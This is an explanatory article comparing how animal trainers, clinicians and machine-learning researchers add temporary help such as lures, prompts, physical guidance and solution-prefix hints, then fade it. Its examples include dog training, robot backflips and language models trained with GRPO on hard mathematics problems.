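# Scaffolded and Compositional Training: How Human Teachers Add Temporary Help for Learning Agents, Remove It, and Combine Skills

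## What scaffolded training is

In scaffolded training, a teacher gives a learner temporary help with a task and later removes the help, so that the learner ends up doing the task alone. The target behavior is what the learner should do at the end, without help. Scaffolded training is often combined with compositional training, in which the teacher splits a task into parts, teaches the parts and joins them. Animal trainers and schoolteachers have long worked this way, and engineers now do the same with robots and with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in a text and continue it.

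Teaching a dog to lie down shows how a trainer adds help and then removes it. The trainer holds a piece of food at the dog's nose, lowers it to the floor and draws it slowly away. The dog follows with its head until its elbows reach the floor, and then it gets the food. After several repetitions, the trainer makes the same movement with an empty hand and rewards the dog with food from a pocket. Once the dog lies down for the empty hand, the trainer says "down" just before moving, and over many trials makes the movement smaller until only the word is left. The dog's behavior hardly changes after the first success, but its cue changes from the food to the hand and then to the word. The dog trainer Carmen LeBlanc describes the same process for "sit" in *Are ‘Free-Shaped’ Dogs Better Problem Solvers?* (2014).

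Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) used a comparable method in *EFGCL* to teach a four-legged robot to do a backflip. They took the idea from gymnastics, where a coach supports the athlete's body during a new skill. In their simulator, an outside force lifts the robot's front shoulders for a tenth of a second, and the force shrinks as the robot succeeds more often. Without the force, the robot did not learn the flip in any of ten training runs. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gave small language models hard mathematics problems and the opening part of a worked solution to each. The model had to write the rest, and the given part shrank to nothing by the end of training.

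In all of these cases, a reward strengthens only what the learner does, so a learner that never does the right thing never earns one. The teacher therefore changes the situation until the learner does the right thing, rewards it, and then gradually changes the situation back. But the help serves a different purpose in each case. Any healthy dog can already lie down, and a patient trainer could wait for it to do so. The lure saves the waiting, and most of the lesson goes into teaching the dog to lie down when it hears a word. The robot cannot do a backflip yet, and the force lets it discover one by chance. The language model is somewhere in between, because before training, the model that Beliaev mainly studied could solve about a third of a set of hard test problems when given sixteen attempts at each.

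### The trainer's vocabulary

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely to happen again. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 article for amateurs, the psychologist B. F. Skinner recommended food as a reinforcer for a hungry dog and warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect. Because tossing food is too slow, he advised pairing it with the click of a toy "cricket" until the click itself worked as a reinforcer.

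A cue is a signal the learner can perceive that indicates when a behavior will be rewarded. Stimulus control is the degree to which a particular cue determines whether the behavior occurs. In LeBlanc's example, a mother rewards a dog for sitting and her child does not, and the dog comes to sit much more readily for the mother. In Skinner's example, a pigeon gets food for pecking a card printed PECK and a period of darkness for pecking one printed DON'T PECK. It soon pecks only the first card. Skinner offered this as a way to make a pigeon appear to read, though it is responding only to the look of the print.

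A scaffold is any help during training that the teacher intends to remove. A prompt is a scaffold that comes before or during the response and makes the right response likely, such as a pointing finger. (People who use language models also call any text they type a "prompt", but "input" is a safer name for that text.) A lure is a prompt that the learner follows, such as food in the trainer's hand. Fading means gradually removing a scaffold while the behavior continues. When fading works, stimulus control transfers from the prompt to the cue that should govern the behavior. A probe is a trial the teacher runs without the scaffold to check whether this transfer has happened.

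*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (2020) gives the usual definition of shaping as "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". To get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, Skinner would first reinforce any movement, then only turns toward the cupboard, steps nearer to it, and finally movements of the nose toward the handle. He estimated that a beginner would need about five minutes. LeBlanc distinguishes shaping, which builds a behavior the animal does not yet have, from fading, which changes what controls a behavior it already has. In practice, trainers combine the two. If a dog follows the food only halfway to the floor, for example, the trainer may reward that at first.

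Chaining means teaching a sequence one step at a time, starting from either the first step or the last. Skinner did something close to this when he taught a pigeon to play a toy piano. The pigeon first learned to press one key, then had to complete a two-note sequence to earn food. The trainer then added notes, building up to tunes of four or five. In subskill composition, the learner acquires skills separately and then has to use them together in whatever order the task requires. For example, a robot that can explore a room and recharge its battery still has to learn when to stop exploring and recharge.

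### How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning applies the principle of reinforcement to machines by training a policy, a rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does. The policy for Yoneda and colleagues' robot chooses movements based on observations that include the positions and speeds of the robot's 13 joints and the direction of gravity relative to its body. The policy is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The reward is a score that a program computes. For the backflip, it rises with how far the robot has rotated and includes a bonus for standing steadily afterwards. Training consists of running many rollouts, scoring them, and adjusting the network's numbers so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely.

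Yoneda and colleagues changed the physics during training but kept this reward the same, with no partial credit for particular movements. Skinner's shaping instead keeps the environment the same and raises the standard for a reward.

For a language model the observation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. A rollout is one full written solution. On a mathematics problem the reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. In the version Beliaev used, each attempt *i* in a group of *G* gets an "advantage" equal to its own reward minus the group's average:

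A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The model then shifts toward what it did in the two correct attempts. If all eight are wrong, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight are correct.

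When every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to learn from. Hints turn some of these failures into successes by adding text to the input during training. A hint that gives the opening of a worked solution is called a solution prefix. Beliaev adjusted the length of the prefixes so that about half of the attempts succeeded, because the advantages of the correct attempts have the largest sum at that rate: 2.0 with four successes in eight, compared with 1.5 with two and 0.875 with one. In *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues also had a model continue from partial solutions, using an equal mix of problems with and without them. The model gradually learned to solve the unaided versions. The Chinese company Baidu has used the method in a large commercial system. According to its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), it attached the first part of a worked line of thought to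 hard questions and reduced the share it revealed on a schedule.

### Where the ideas came from

Shaping by hand dates from 1943. According to the psychologist Gail Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Skinner and two students trained a pigeon to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. In Skinner's earlier experiments, an apparatus had delivered all the rewards. He had written in 1937 as though he had already shaped rats by hand, but conceded some forty years later that he had not. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in an article by Skinner that included instructions for training dogs. Peterson thinks that Skinner had probably never trained a dog that way when he wrote them. The magazine *LOOK* challenged him to do it. A reporter brought him a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to get her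 to run up a wall, which she did within twenty minutes.

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976, in a paper on how a tutor helps a child build a wooden pyramid puzzle. They used it for help that lets a novice do what "would be beyond his unassisted efforts". Roy Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory at about that time, argues in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) that fading, the gradual removal of help, is part of what the word means. He uses "distributed intelligence" for help that is meant to stay, such as the computer many people need to do their work. Pea traces the word "fading" in this literature to 1989. Psychologists in Skinner's tradition had been publishing on fading procedures with children since the late 1960s, so the two traditions seem to have arrived at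 the same idea separately.

The evidence for scaffolding in education is more limited than its fame suggests. The education writer Carl Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the 1976 paper described a single tutor. The experiment that followed in 1978 had 32 children, eight per teaching method, and found a very large benefit from giving more help after a failure and less after a success. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Its tutors followed this rule about as accurately as the original tutors had, but the children they taught did no better alone afterwards than children who had simply watched a demonstration or heard instructions. This is evidence against the rule for this task and age, but not against temporary help in general, because every group received some help.

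The rule that failed with the children is close to one now used in machine training. Both the robot's supporting force and Beliaev's prefixes shrink as success rises. The rule has better support in machine training. With the same computing budget, Beliaev's adjusted prefixes led to 48.2 percent correct on unseen problems without help, compared with 36.2 percent for prefixes of fixed lengths. A program can measure success over thousands of attempts before changing anything, while a tutor has to judge from one child's last move.

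Roboticists began using shaping in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) trained simulated and real robots with rewards, and got the best results when both the robot's control program and the order of training matched the structure of the desired behavior. In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997) built a computer model of shaping by successive approximations and used it to teach a mobile robot several different tasks, all starting from one built-in behavior. Touretzky and Saksida (1997) explained in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots* that they drew on animal training because animals learned far more complicated behavior from rewards than robots then did, and because reinforcement learning lacked several of the trainer's tools, including the conditioned reinforcer (Skinner's click)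 and the explicit teaching of sequences.

### Three results that look the same during training

Suppose the dog has lain down on each of the last twenty trials, and each time the trainer said "down", moved a hand slightly, and stood by the same kitchen mat. We can't tell from these trials why the dog lies down. It may have learned the target behavior, in which case it would also lie down at the word in a park, with the trainer's hands still. It may be responding to the hand and ignoring the word. This would be scaffold dependence, which means succeeding with the scaffold and failing without it. Or it may lie down because it is on the mat. The mat would then be a spurious cue, a feature that predicted reward in training but that the teacher didn't mean the learner to respond to.

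*Incremental Robot Shaping*, a late-1990s paper by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, makes a related distinction. When a trained robot falls short, either it has not learned what the trainer taught, or it has learned correctly but the trainer taught the wrong thing. If a learner depends on the help or follows a spurious cue, the teaching is usually at fault. For example, a dog that has only ever earned food when a hand moved has correctly learned what it was taught.

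Real cases of all three exist. The robot's flips count as learned because the policies also worked on the physical machine, without any outside force to help. At least some of the mathematics problems count as learned too. After training, Beliaev's model solved about 17 percent of the problems it had previously failed in all sixteen attempts, and it did so in a single attempt with no prefix. Dependence is familiar from the teaching of autistic children, where *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* (Schreibman, Dawson and colleagues, 2015) reports that highly structured lessons taught skills effectively but sometimes left the children overdependent on prompts. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same worry, that a hint can produce a good mixture of right and wrong attempts, and so plenty of training signal, without improving what the model does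 when the hint is gone.

Agnes the Dalmatian was probably responding to a spurious cue. Skinner had taped horizontal stripes to the wall so that he could judge how high she was jumping, and Peterson thinks, from the photographs, that she was jumping at the stripes. Peterson reports no trial on a bare wall that would settle the question. The evidence is stronger for Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to slight movements that his owner did not know he was making. Pea brings up Hans because he has the same doubt about students who produce good scientific explanations in software that gives them the right headings.

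A spurious cue is harder to detect than dependence because the teacher does not know it is there. If a dog has been following the trainer's hand, the trainer can detect this by keeping their hands still during a probe. A dog that responds to the mat will pass the same probe if the trainer runs it on the mat. To detect that cue, the trainer has to say the word somewhere else, and also stand by the mat and say nothing.

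## Getting the first correct performance

A trainer cannot test why a dog lies down until the dog has done it at least once, and reward alone cannot produce that first performance. The Oregon Humane Society's guide for owners, *How to Teach Your Dog Something New*, calls this "the tricky part" of training.

A trainer who wants a short, common behavior can wait for it and reward it, which trainers call capturing. Waiting stops working as the behavior gets longer. If a task takes ten steps and the learner chooses at random among four actions at each step, only about one attempt in a million (4¹⁰) will be entirely correct. A trainer who instead rewards the first step, then the first two, and so on, can expect about four tries per step, or forty in all, if the learner remembers each step after a single reward. Real learners remember less well and need more tries, but probably still far fewer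 than a million. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (2025) makes the general point that unguided exploration is impractical when an animal could do a great many different things, whatever learning rule the animal uses.

### When help is too weak or too strong

With GRPO, a language model learns from a group of attempts only if some are right and some are wrong. How often that happens depends on the number of attempts, G, and on the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all of them succeed with probability p^G. Every other outcome is mixed, so

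P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

*POPE* used groups of eight attempts in training. If the model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, all eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 0.923, so only about 8 percent of groups are mixed, with both successes and failures. At a success rate of 50 percent, the probability that all eight fail is 1/256, as is the probability that all eight succeed, so more than 99 percent of groups are mixed. At 99 percent, all eight succeed with probability 0.923, and again only about 8 percent of groups are mixed. A hint that nearly always leads to the right answer therefore wastes as much computing as one that hardly ever does.

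Extra attempts can make up for weak help. With 64 attempts instead of eight, a problem with a 1 percent success rate produces a mixed group 47 percent of the time, but sampling takes eight times as much compute. If the model has no chance of success, extra attempts don't help. The formula also gives only the probability of a mixed group, not how much the model learns from it. A long solution prefix could bring the success rate to 50 percent and still teach the model little except how to finish other people's solutions.

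Dogs do not need this balance, because a dog gets food for every correct response, whether or not it has made mistakes lately. LeBlanc describes experiments from the 1930s to the 1960s in which careful enough training taught learners to tell signals apart with few or no errors. So a lure that works every time is not too strong in the way a hint can be. The danger is that the dog attends only to the food.

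### Choosing the kind of help

The main attraction of shaping is that it leaves no food lure to remove. Its main drawback is that learners make mistakes. According to LeBlanc, researchers have blamed shaping for aggression, tantrums and apathy in children and animals that lost rewards when they made mistakes. The trainer also has to guess how large each step should be. A learner can get stuck on an early approximation if the trainer rewards it for too long, or lose it if the trainer moves on too soon. LeBlanc found no study that directly tested enthusiasts' claim that shaping makes dogs more creative, and points out that shaping narrows the range of behavior by design.

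Luring is quicker when food can prompt the movement. The dog must want the food but still be able to pay attention to something else, so LeBlanc recommends a treat that the dog likes more than a dry biscuit but less than its favorite food.

Waiting and food can both fail. In Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), *The click is not the trick*, untrained shelter puppies had 25 minutes to produce a first response. Thirteen of 110 failed to sit when given no prompt, and 9 of 84 failed to touch a hand with food in it. The tasks are too different for these figures to rank the two methods, but they show that even an easy lure does not work for every animal.

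Physical guidance means moving the learner's body through the behavior. LeBlanc reports that textbooks classify it as one of the more intrusive prompts, and animals find force unpleasant. That objection does not apply to a simulated robot, and luring cannot replace physical guidance for some movements. Yoneda and colleagues' robot could not follow a lure into a backflip because its policy could not yet produce one.

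Demonstration suits a learner that can match what it sees to its own body, which many animals cannot do without special training. If a learner can read the start of a solution and build on it, a teacher can use that start as a hint. Such hints take little work to prepare, because many hard mathematics problems already have written solutions.

### What the animal experiments compared

The clearest result in dogs favors demonstration. In *Social learning in dog training*, Fugazza and Miklósi (2015) compared shaping with "Do as I do", a method in which a dog first learns to copy familiar actions on the command "Do it!" and can later copy new ones. Twenty dog-owner pairs used demonstration, and 18 used shaping with a clicker, a small noisemaker like Skinner's cricket. The researchers told owners in the shaping group not to lure or cue their dogs. Each pair had 30 minutes to get five correct performances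 in a row.

On the task of opening a sliding cabinet door, 19 of the 20 demonstration pairs succeeded, compared with 12 of the 18 shaping pairs. On the task of jumping in the air, 14 of 20 demonstration pairs and 7 of 18 shaping pairs succeeded, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Owners who had succeeded with their second task then taught the dog a word for it. A day later, while the owner stood still with eyes closed, 11 of 14 demonstration dogs responded to the word in a new place, compared with 1 of 11 shaped dogs. In the training area, all 14 demonstration dogs and 8 of the 11 shaped dogs responded.

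These differences are large, but Fugazza and Miklósi recruited each owner for the method that owner already used instead of assigning pairs at random. The demonstration dogs had already passed an exam in their method, and the 30 minutes exclude the time they had spent learning to copy. An owner whose dog already imitates has good reason to use demonstration, but this experiment does not settle whether it is worth teaching a dog to imitate in order to save time later.

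Most other experimenters have studied what should follow the behavior rather than how to bring it about. In three experiments with 89, 75 and 90 puppies, Gilchrist and colleagues randomly assigned each puppy to get food alone, food after the spoken sound "chee", or food after a click. The only reliable difference was that puppies trained with food alone learned to sit for longer than those that heard "chee", with the clicker group in between. The researchers excluded every puppy that never produced a first response, so their comparison covers only what happened after that response.

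*Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of ten piglets learning to fetch an object. The piglets trained with a click needed fewer repetitions than those that heard "very good". The click helped with steps the trainer had to lure or shape, but not with steps the trainer could capture. In a later test, the clicker group was worse at choosing a rewarded object over a new one. The trainer lured both groups at the same points, so the experiment does not test the effect of luring.

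Reviews of the field do not supply the missing evidence. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) searched for peer-reviewed experiments that compared clicker training with a control condition and found five. *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) used broader criteria and found 34 relevant studies. It pooled six of them and calculated an effect of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. That effect is relative to a period of no training, so it shows that this kind of training works, but not that it works better than another kind.

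Trainers disagree about luring and shaping, but no controlled experiment of a useful size seems to have compared how fast animals learn with each method or how well they perform afterwards. The clicker studies don't answer this question, because trainers can use a clicker with either method. The closest published comparison is *A Case Study on the Behavioural Effect of Positive Reinforcement Training* (Jønholt, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2021), in which five lured mini pigs and three clicker-trained ones all walked across an unfamiliar surface. The clicker-trained pigs had practiced more procedures beforehand, and they followed a target stick, which is itself a prompt. In *Comparison of Two Positive Training Methods in Training Therapy Dogs*, Cevrioglu planned a direct test with ten dogs in two groups, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

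Stale Cheerios' *Target, lure, or free-shape?* describes an informal trial by the trainer Kay Laurence. Laurence taught three behaviors to three border collies and gave each dog a different method for each behavior. The methods were luring, shaping and targeting, in which the dog follows an object it has learned to touch. Every dog learned all three behaviors. Shaping seemed to work better for stepping into a box and luring for walking along a line, while the method made no difference for going around a cone. Only one dog learned each behavior by each method, so differences between the dogs could explain any of these results as well as the methods could. Still, the best method plausibly depends on the behavior, and nothing in the controlled studies contradicts that.

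### A robot dog that never sees the lure

In *Teaching Robots Like Dogs*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used luring, a technique borrowed from dog trainers, to teach a four-legged robot to respond to gestures and speech. They call their system LURE. They first gave the robot a controller that could move it toward any point they specified and clear obstacles on the way. The robot still had to learn to connect a person's command to a point on the floor.

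Teaching takes two people. One gives the command, for instance by pointing and saying "go there". The other uses a teaching rod to lead the robot to where it should go. Ten times a second, the system records the robot's state, the obstacles, the gesture, the words and the target position marked by the rod. The researchers recorded less than an hour of data this way, covering six tasks: going to a spot, coming to the person, following at the person's side, coming around a box, jumping over a box, and zigzagging between tires.

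The rest of the training happens in simulation. The researchers rebuild each scene and replay the gestures and words to a navigation policy, which has to output the point that the robot should head for. Training adjusts the policy to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖g* − π(c, x, ρ)‖²

Here π is the policy, c is the command (gesture and speech), x is the robot's state, ρ is a map of the obstacles, and g* is the recorded position of the rod. The expression is the squared distance between the point the policy chose and the point the rod marked.

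The rod appears only in g*, the correct answer that the training program uses to score the policy. From the start, LURE's policy receives only the gesture, the speech, the robot's state and the obstacles as inputs, so it cannot come to depend on the rod, and there is no lure to fade. (The controller follows the rod during recording, but it would follow any point and learns nothing from this one.) A dog trainer who leads a dog with food has to let the dog see it, and must later transfer control from the food to the word. Engineers can avoid this step because they decide what the policy observes.

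A policy that never receives the rod as an input can still rely on spurious cues in its other inputs. Yoon and colleagues trained a version that could work without one kind of command. When given speech alone, it still jumped over the box in 67 percent of tests because it could locate the box without a gesture, but it never succeeded on the zigzag task. To keep the policy from memorizing particular layouts, the researchers added distracting objects to the simulated scenes and varied the spacing.

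One problem with having so few recordings is that they show the robot only where a person led it, so a policy trained on them alone would get no training in recovering from its own mistakes. The researchers let the half-trained policy steer the simulated robot. Wherever the robot strayed, the correct answer was still the direction to the rod's recorded position. They also pushed the robot at random and varied its weight to make it stray more.

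The other problem is timing. The person giving commands had waited for the robot to finish each movement, but the recorded commands play back on a fixed schedule, and early in training the simulated robot was too slow to keep up. The researchers used a method they call progressive goal cueing, in which the simulation holds each command and its goal until the robot reaches that goal. They applied the hold with a probability of one half at each time step and otherwise let the recording advance, so that the robot would not learn to respond slowly. The hold is also a scaffold, and it fades on its own because the simulation doesn't need to wait for a robot that arrives on time.

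With goal cueing switched off, the finished policy succeeded in an average of 97.15 percent of tests in simulated reconstructions of the recorded scenes. The physical robot completed an obstacle course of tires and a box five times in a row, but the user had to wear a motion-capture suit and the researchers measured the obstacles in advance. The policy also depended on one person's way of gesturing. For three new users, simulated success was between 64 and 81 percent. It rose to between 92 and 99 percent after the researchers trained the policy further on about four and a half minutes of recordings from each user.

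### Hard problems and ray interference

*POPE* uses mathematics problems that a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed to solve in 128 attempts, so they come close to the case where the right behavior never occurs. For each problem, the researchers tried openings of several lengths from a human-written solution and kept the shortest one that let the model succeed at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Unlike Beliaev's prefixes, these openings stayed the same length throughout training.

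The researchers also tried training the model without hints. They rewarded it for less predictable word choices, hoping it would stumble on a solution, but this made its output more and more random without making more problems solvable. Training directly for at least one success in several attempts did worse than ordinary training. This method gives some of the credit to wrong attempts to encourage variety, and the model still learns nothing when every attempt fails.

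The researchers mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones that the model already solved about 30 percent of the time. The easier problems looked more promising because the model might learn techniques from them that it could combine on the hard ones. Success on the hard problems rose faster at first but leveled off below what the model reached by training on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems that the model solved about 60 percent of the time gave even worse results.

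*POPE* attributes this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward at the expense of where it does not. By the mixed-outcome formula, 94 percent of groups of eight are mixed at a 30 percent success rate, but fewer than 5 percent are mixed at 0.57 percent, the model's average on the hard set before training. This suggests that nearly all the adjustments come from the easy problems. Those adjustments change the same network that has to solve the hard ones.

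A smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one supports this account. Adding an unrelated easy problem made the model learn the hard problem more slowly than it would have without the easy one. An easy problem closely related to the hard one did less harm, even though the two easy problems were about equally difficult for the model at the start. What easy practice has in common with the harder task therefore matters, and easiness alone does not make practice harmful.

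The table shows the main results as percentages. "One try" is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and "16 tries" is the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts is correct. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions from 2025, and HMMT is harder.

| Training problems | Hard set, one try | Hard set, 16 tries | AIME, one try | HMMT, one try | HMMT, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
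| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 67.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone did surprisingly well, raising single-try success from 0.6 to 13.6 percent. The original model evidently had a small chance of solving them, and in the two-problem experiment, learning was fast after a first lucky success. Hints added about two more percentage points with one try and ten with sixteen tries. They helped far more when the training set also contained many easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems, single-try success was 2.2 percent without hints and 14.0 percent with them. This result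 may be more useful, since developers usually train on broad mixtures.

Mixing in easier problems did not help on the hard set, but it raised AIME scores considerably, probably because many AIME problems are about as hard as the ones added. When training included 1,000 of these easier problems, hints made almost no difference on AIME and helped mainly on HMMT.

### Why guided success carries over

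When the researchers trained the model to copy full human solutions, its single-try success rate on the hard set was only 2.0 percent, and its AIME score fell from 48.1 to 33.9. This is probably because people write up solutions very differently from the way the model works through a problem. LURE's policy does well by matching recorded answers, but each answer is a point on the floor, in the same form that the robot's controller already uses.

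*POPE* offers an explanation for why practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them, even though the model never learns to write the hints. In this account, a hard problem has some intermediate positions from which the model could finish if it reached them. The hint puts the model in such a position, and reinforcement learning teaches it to finish from there. The unaided problem is then easier, because the model only has to reach one of these positions and not the final answer.

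The model still has to reach a correct answer without the hint. The researchers think this is possible because models of this kind often go back over their work by restating the problem, checking earlier steps and starting again. When the model does this after a hint, it passes through positions closer to the start that it could also have reached by itself, and it then earns rewards from those positions too.

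To test this, the researchers changed the instruction that came with each hint. The original told the model to study the partial solution and continue it, while the new one told it to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, which should reduce the overlap between guided and unguided attempts. With the new instruction, the model solved more problems when it had hints but fewer when it did not. In one problem the researchers examined closely, the model trained with the original instruction used ideas from the human solution even when working alone, while the other model took a different approach. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new instruction also changed how the model wrote its guided solutions, and this may have affected the results. A developer who compared the two instructions only by success with hints would have chosen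 the new one, even though it led to worse results without them.

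## Fading prompts for animals and people

A dog that lies down by following food to the floor on every trial has learned to follow food, but its owner wants it to lie down on hearing a word, even when the owner is across the room and has no free hand.

### From food to word

Dog trainers broadly agree on the steps. AKC, the American Kennel Club, and Whole Dog Journal's *Advanced Dog Training Methods* give versions that fit together like this:

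1. The trainer lures the dog down with food.
2. The trainer repeats the movement with an empty hand and pays from a pocket.
3. The trainer makes the movement smaller. If the pointing finger used to stop nine inches from the floor, it now stops at 12 inches for several repetitions, then at 15.
4. The trainer says "down", waits a few seconds, and points only if the dog is still standing.
5. The trainer says "down" and keeps still.

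The steps can overlap. The AKC tells owners to say the word while they still have food in their hand. Whole Dog Journal tells them to say the word and wait, and to make the gesture smaller only if the dog makes poor progress that way.

The word has to come before the gesture because the dog already understands the gesture. If the trainer speaks and points together, the dog can follow the hand and ignore the word. If the word comes second, the dog has already started to lie down. A word that comes a few seconds early predicts the gesture, and a dog that acts on it gets its food sooner. Owners often overestimate how well the dog has learned the word. Whole Dog Journal suggests pointing without speaking, then speaking without pointing, and says many dogs will lie down for the gesture but stand waiting after the word.

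Some dogs glance at the floor when they hear the cue to lie down, or go halfway down and look up. Whole Dog Journal advises praising the dog then and helping it the rest of the way, but saving the click and the treat until it is fully down, so that it does not get stuck halfway.

Visible food is harder to fade than a gesture because it both guides the dog's nose and shows the dog that a reward is available. An owner who puts the food away removes the guidance and the sign of a reward at once. If the dog then stays standing, it may not know what to do, or it may have learned that an empty hand means no food. Giving the reward from a pocket in step 2 addresses the second problem by teaching the dog that food can follow a movement made with an empty hand.

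Rewarding the dog less often is a separate change from removing the lure. Both guides recommend it once the dog knows the behavior. Whole Dog Journal explains that a dog used to getting food for every sit may quit after a few unrewarded ones, while a dog used to occasional food keeps going. An owner who drops the lure and starts skipping rewards in the same week won't know which change caused a failure.

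### Four ways to schedule the help

Clinicians who teach people with developmental disabilities use similar steps with more explicit rules.

Most-to-least prompting starts with enough help to make success nearly certain and then reduces that help. Barall and Shillingsburg (2026), in *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism*, used it to teach 12 autistic children, aged 3 to 11, to ask for things by pointing. On each trial, the adult set out three objects, including one the child wanted. The strongest prompt, full physical guidance, was to move the child's hand into a point. Weaker prompts were a partial touch, a demonstration with a partial touch, and a demonstration alone. Each child started with the weakest prompt that produced a correct point three times in a row, which was full physical guidance for ten children and a demonstration for two. The adult then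 used judgment to reduce the help from trial to trial.

A child counted as having mastered the skill after pointing without help on every trial of three consecutive five-trial sessions. Nine children reached this standard in 12 to 51 sessions, and they then pointed at objects two, four and six feet away without further teaching. The other three had not learned to point when the clinic stopped teaching them after 47 to 50 sessions.

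With most-to-least prompting, the learner makes few mistakes and earns many rewards. But a teacher who prompts on every trial never sees what the learner would do alone, and so may keep helping for too long.

Least-to-most prompting starts every trial with no help. If the learner does not respond, the teacher gives the weakest prompt, then stronger ones until the learner succeeds. The teacher finds out on each trial how much help the learner still needs. But the learner makes more mistakes and may discover that doing nothing brings help. A dog owner who says "down", waits and then points is using a version with only one prompt.

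Stimulus fading changes the materials rather than the teacher's behavior. For example, the wrong answer may start out faint and slowly become as bright as the right one. This works well for teaching a learner to tell two things apart if the teacher can change the materials gradually.

With time delay, the prompt stays equally strong but comes later. The delay can be constant, such as 15 seconds on every trial, or progressive. Weyman, Imler and Kelly (2024), in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, began with no delay, went to one second, and then repeatedly multiplied the delay by 1.5 and rounded it to a whole number, giving delays of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 18 seconds. The increases are small while the learner is new to waiting and larger later. Time delay also gives learners a reason to respond before the prompt, because they get the reward sooner. Barall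 and Shillingsburg gave the same reward for prompted and unprompted pointing, but they think this difference in timing may have helped the children learn.

*Comparing trial-and-error to errorless learning procedures in training pet dogs* (Handley, Hazel and colleagues, 2023) cites several direct comparisons, but they do not show which of the four schedules is best because they used different tasks and different kinds of help. In one, autistic children learned to identify cartoon characters equally fast and made as many errors whether their teachers used most-to-least prompting or let them learn by trial and error. In another, learners acquired a skill faster with a constant time delay than with stimulus fading. In a third, students who followed instructions through a maze on paper made fewer errors than students who found their own way, but they were slower on a new maze. The maze result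 is a reason not to judge a method by errors during training.

### Learning with few errors

In 1963 the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught pigeons to tell a red key from a green one with almost no mistakes. The pigeons first learned to peck the red key for food. He then introduced the green key, which never produced food. At first it was dark and appeared for only five seconds. Over many presentations he made it brighter and left it on for longer, until the birds ignored a fully lit green key for three minutes at a time. Handley and colleagues put the error rate in this and a later pigeon experiment at 0 to 3 percent. Birds shown the green key at full strength from the start made many more errors, and some flapped their wings and stamped their feet when it was lit.

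A small replication, *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, gave three pigeons the gradual procedure early in training and three others the abrupt procedure late. Two birds in the gradual group learned without errors, and none in the abrupt group did. Because the groups differed in both timing and gradualness, the result could be due to either or both. The experimenters then swapped the roles of the colors, and one of the gradually trained birds needed far more exposure than the others to adjust. One bird is weak evidence, but the maze experiment points in the same direction.

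Handley and colleagues tried to reproduce Terrace's effect with pet dogs, using blue and yellow circles because dogs see red and green poorly. For four dogs, the wrong circle was faded in from 20 percent to full brightness, while another four learned by trial and error. Three dogs in the fading group reached the criterion of eight correct choices out of ten in three consecutive sessions, compared with one in the trial-and-error group. The fading group also showed 1.6 signs of frustration per session, such as whining or scratching at the food dispenser, compared with 8.8 in the other group.

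The evidence that the fading group learned the colors better is weaker than it looks. Over the first eight test sessions, the fading dogs chose correctly on 55 percent of trials and the trial-and-error dogs on 41 percent, but the trial-and-error dogs made no choice on 23 percent of trials. Counting only the trials on which a dog chose, the figures are 57 and 53 percent, and guessing would give 50. The fading group had also had 50 extra trials with the circles before the test began. The statistical tests treated each session as separate evidence, although all the sessions came from the same eight dogs. The experiment does suggest that dogs trained by fading stay willing to work.

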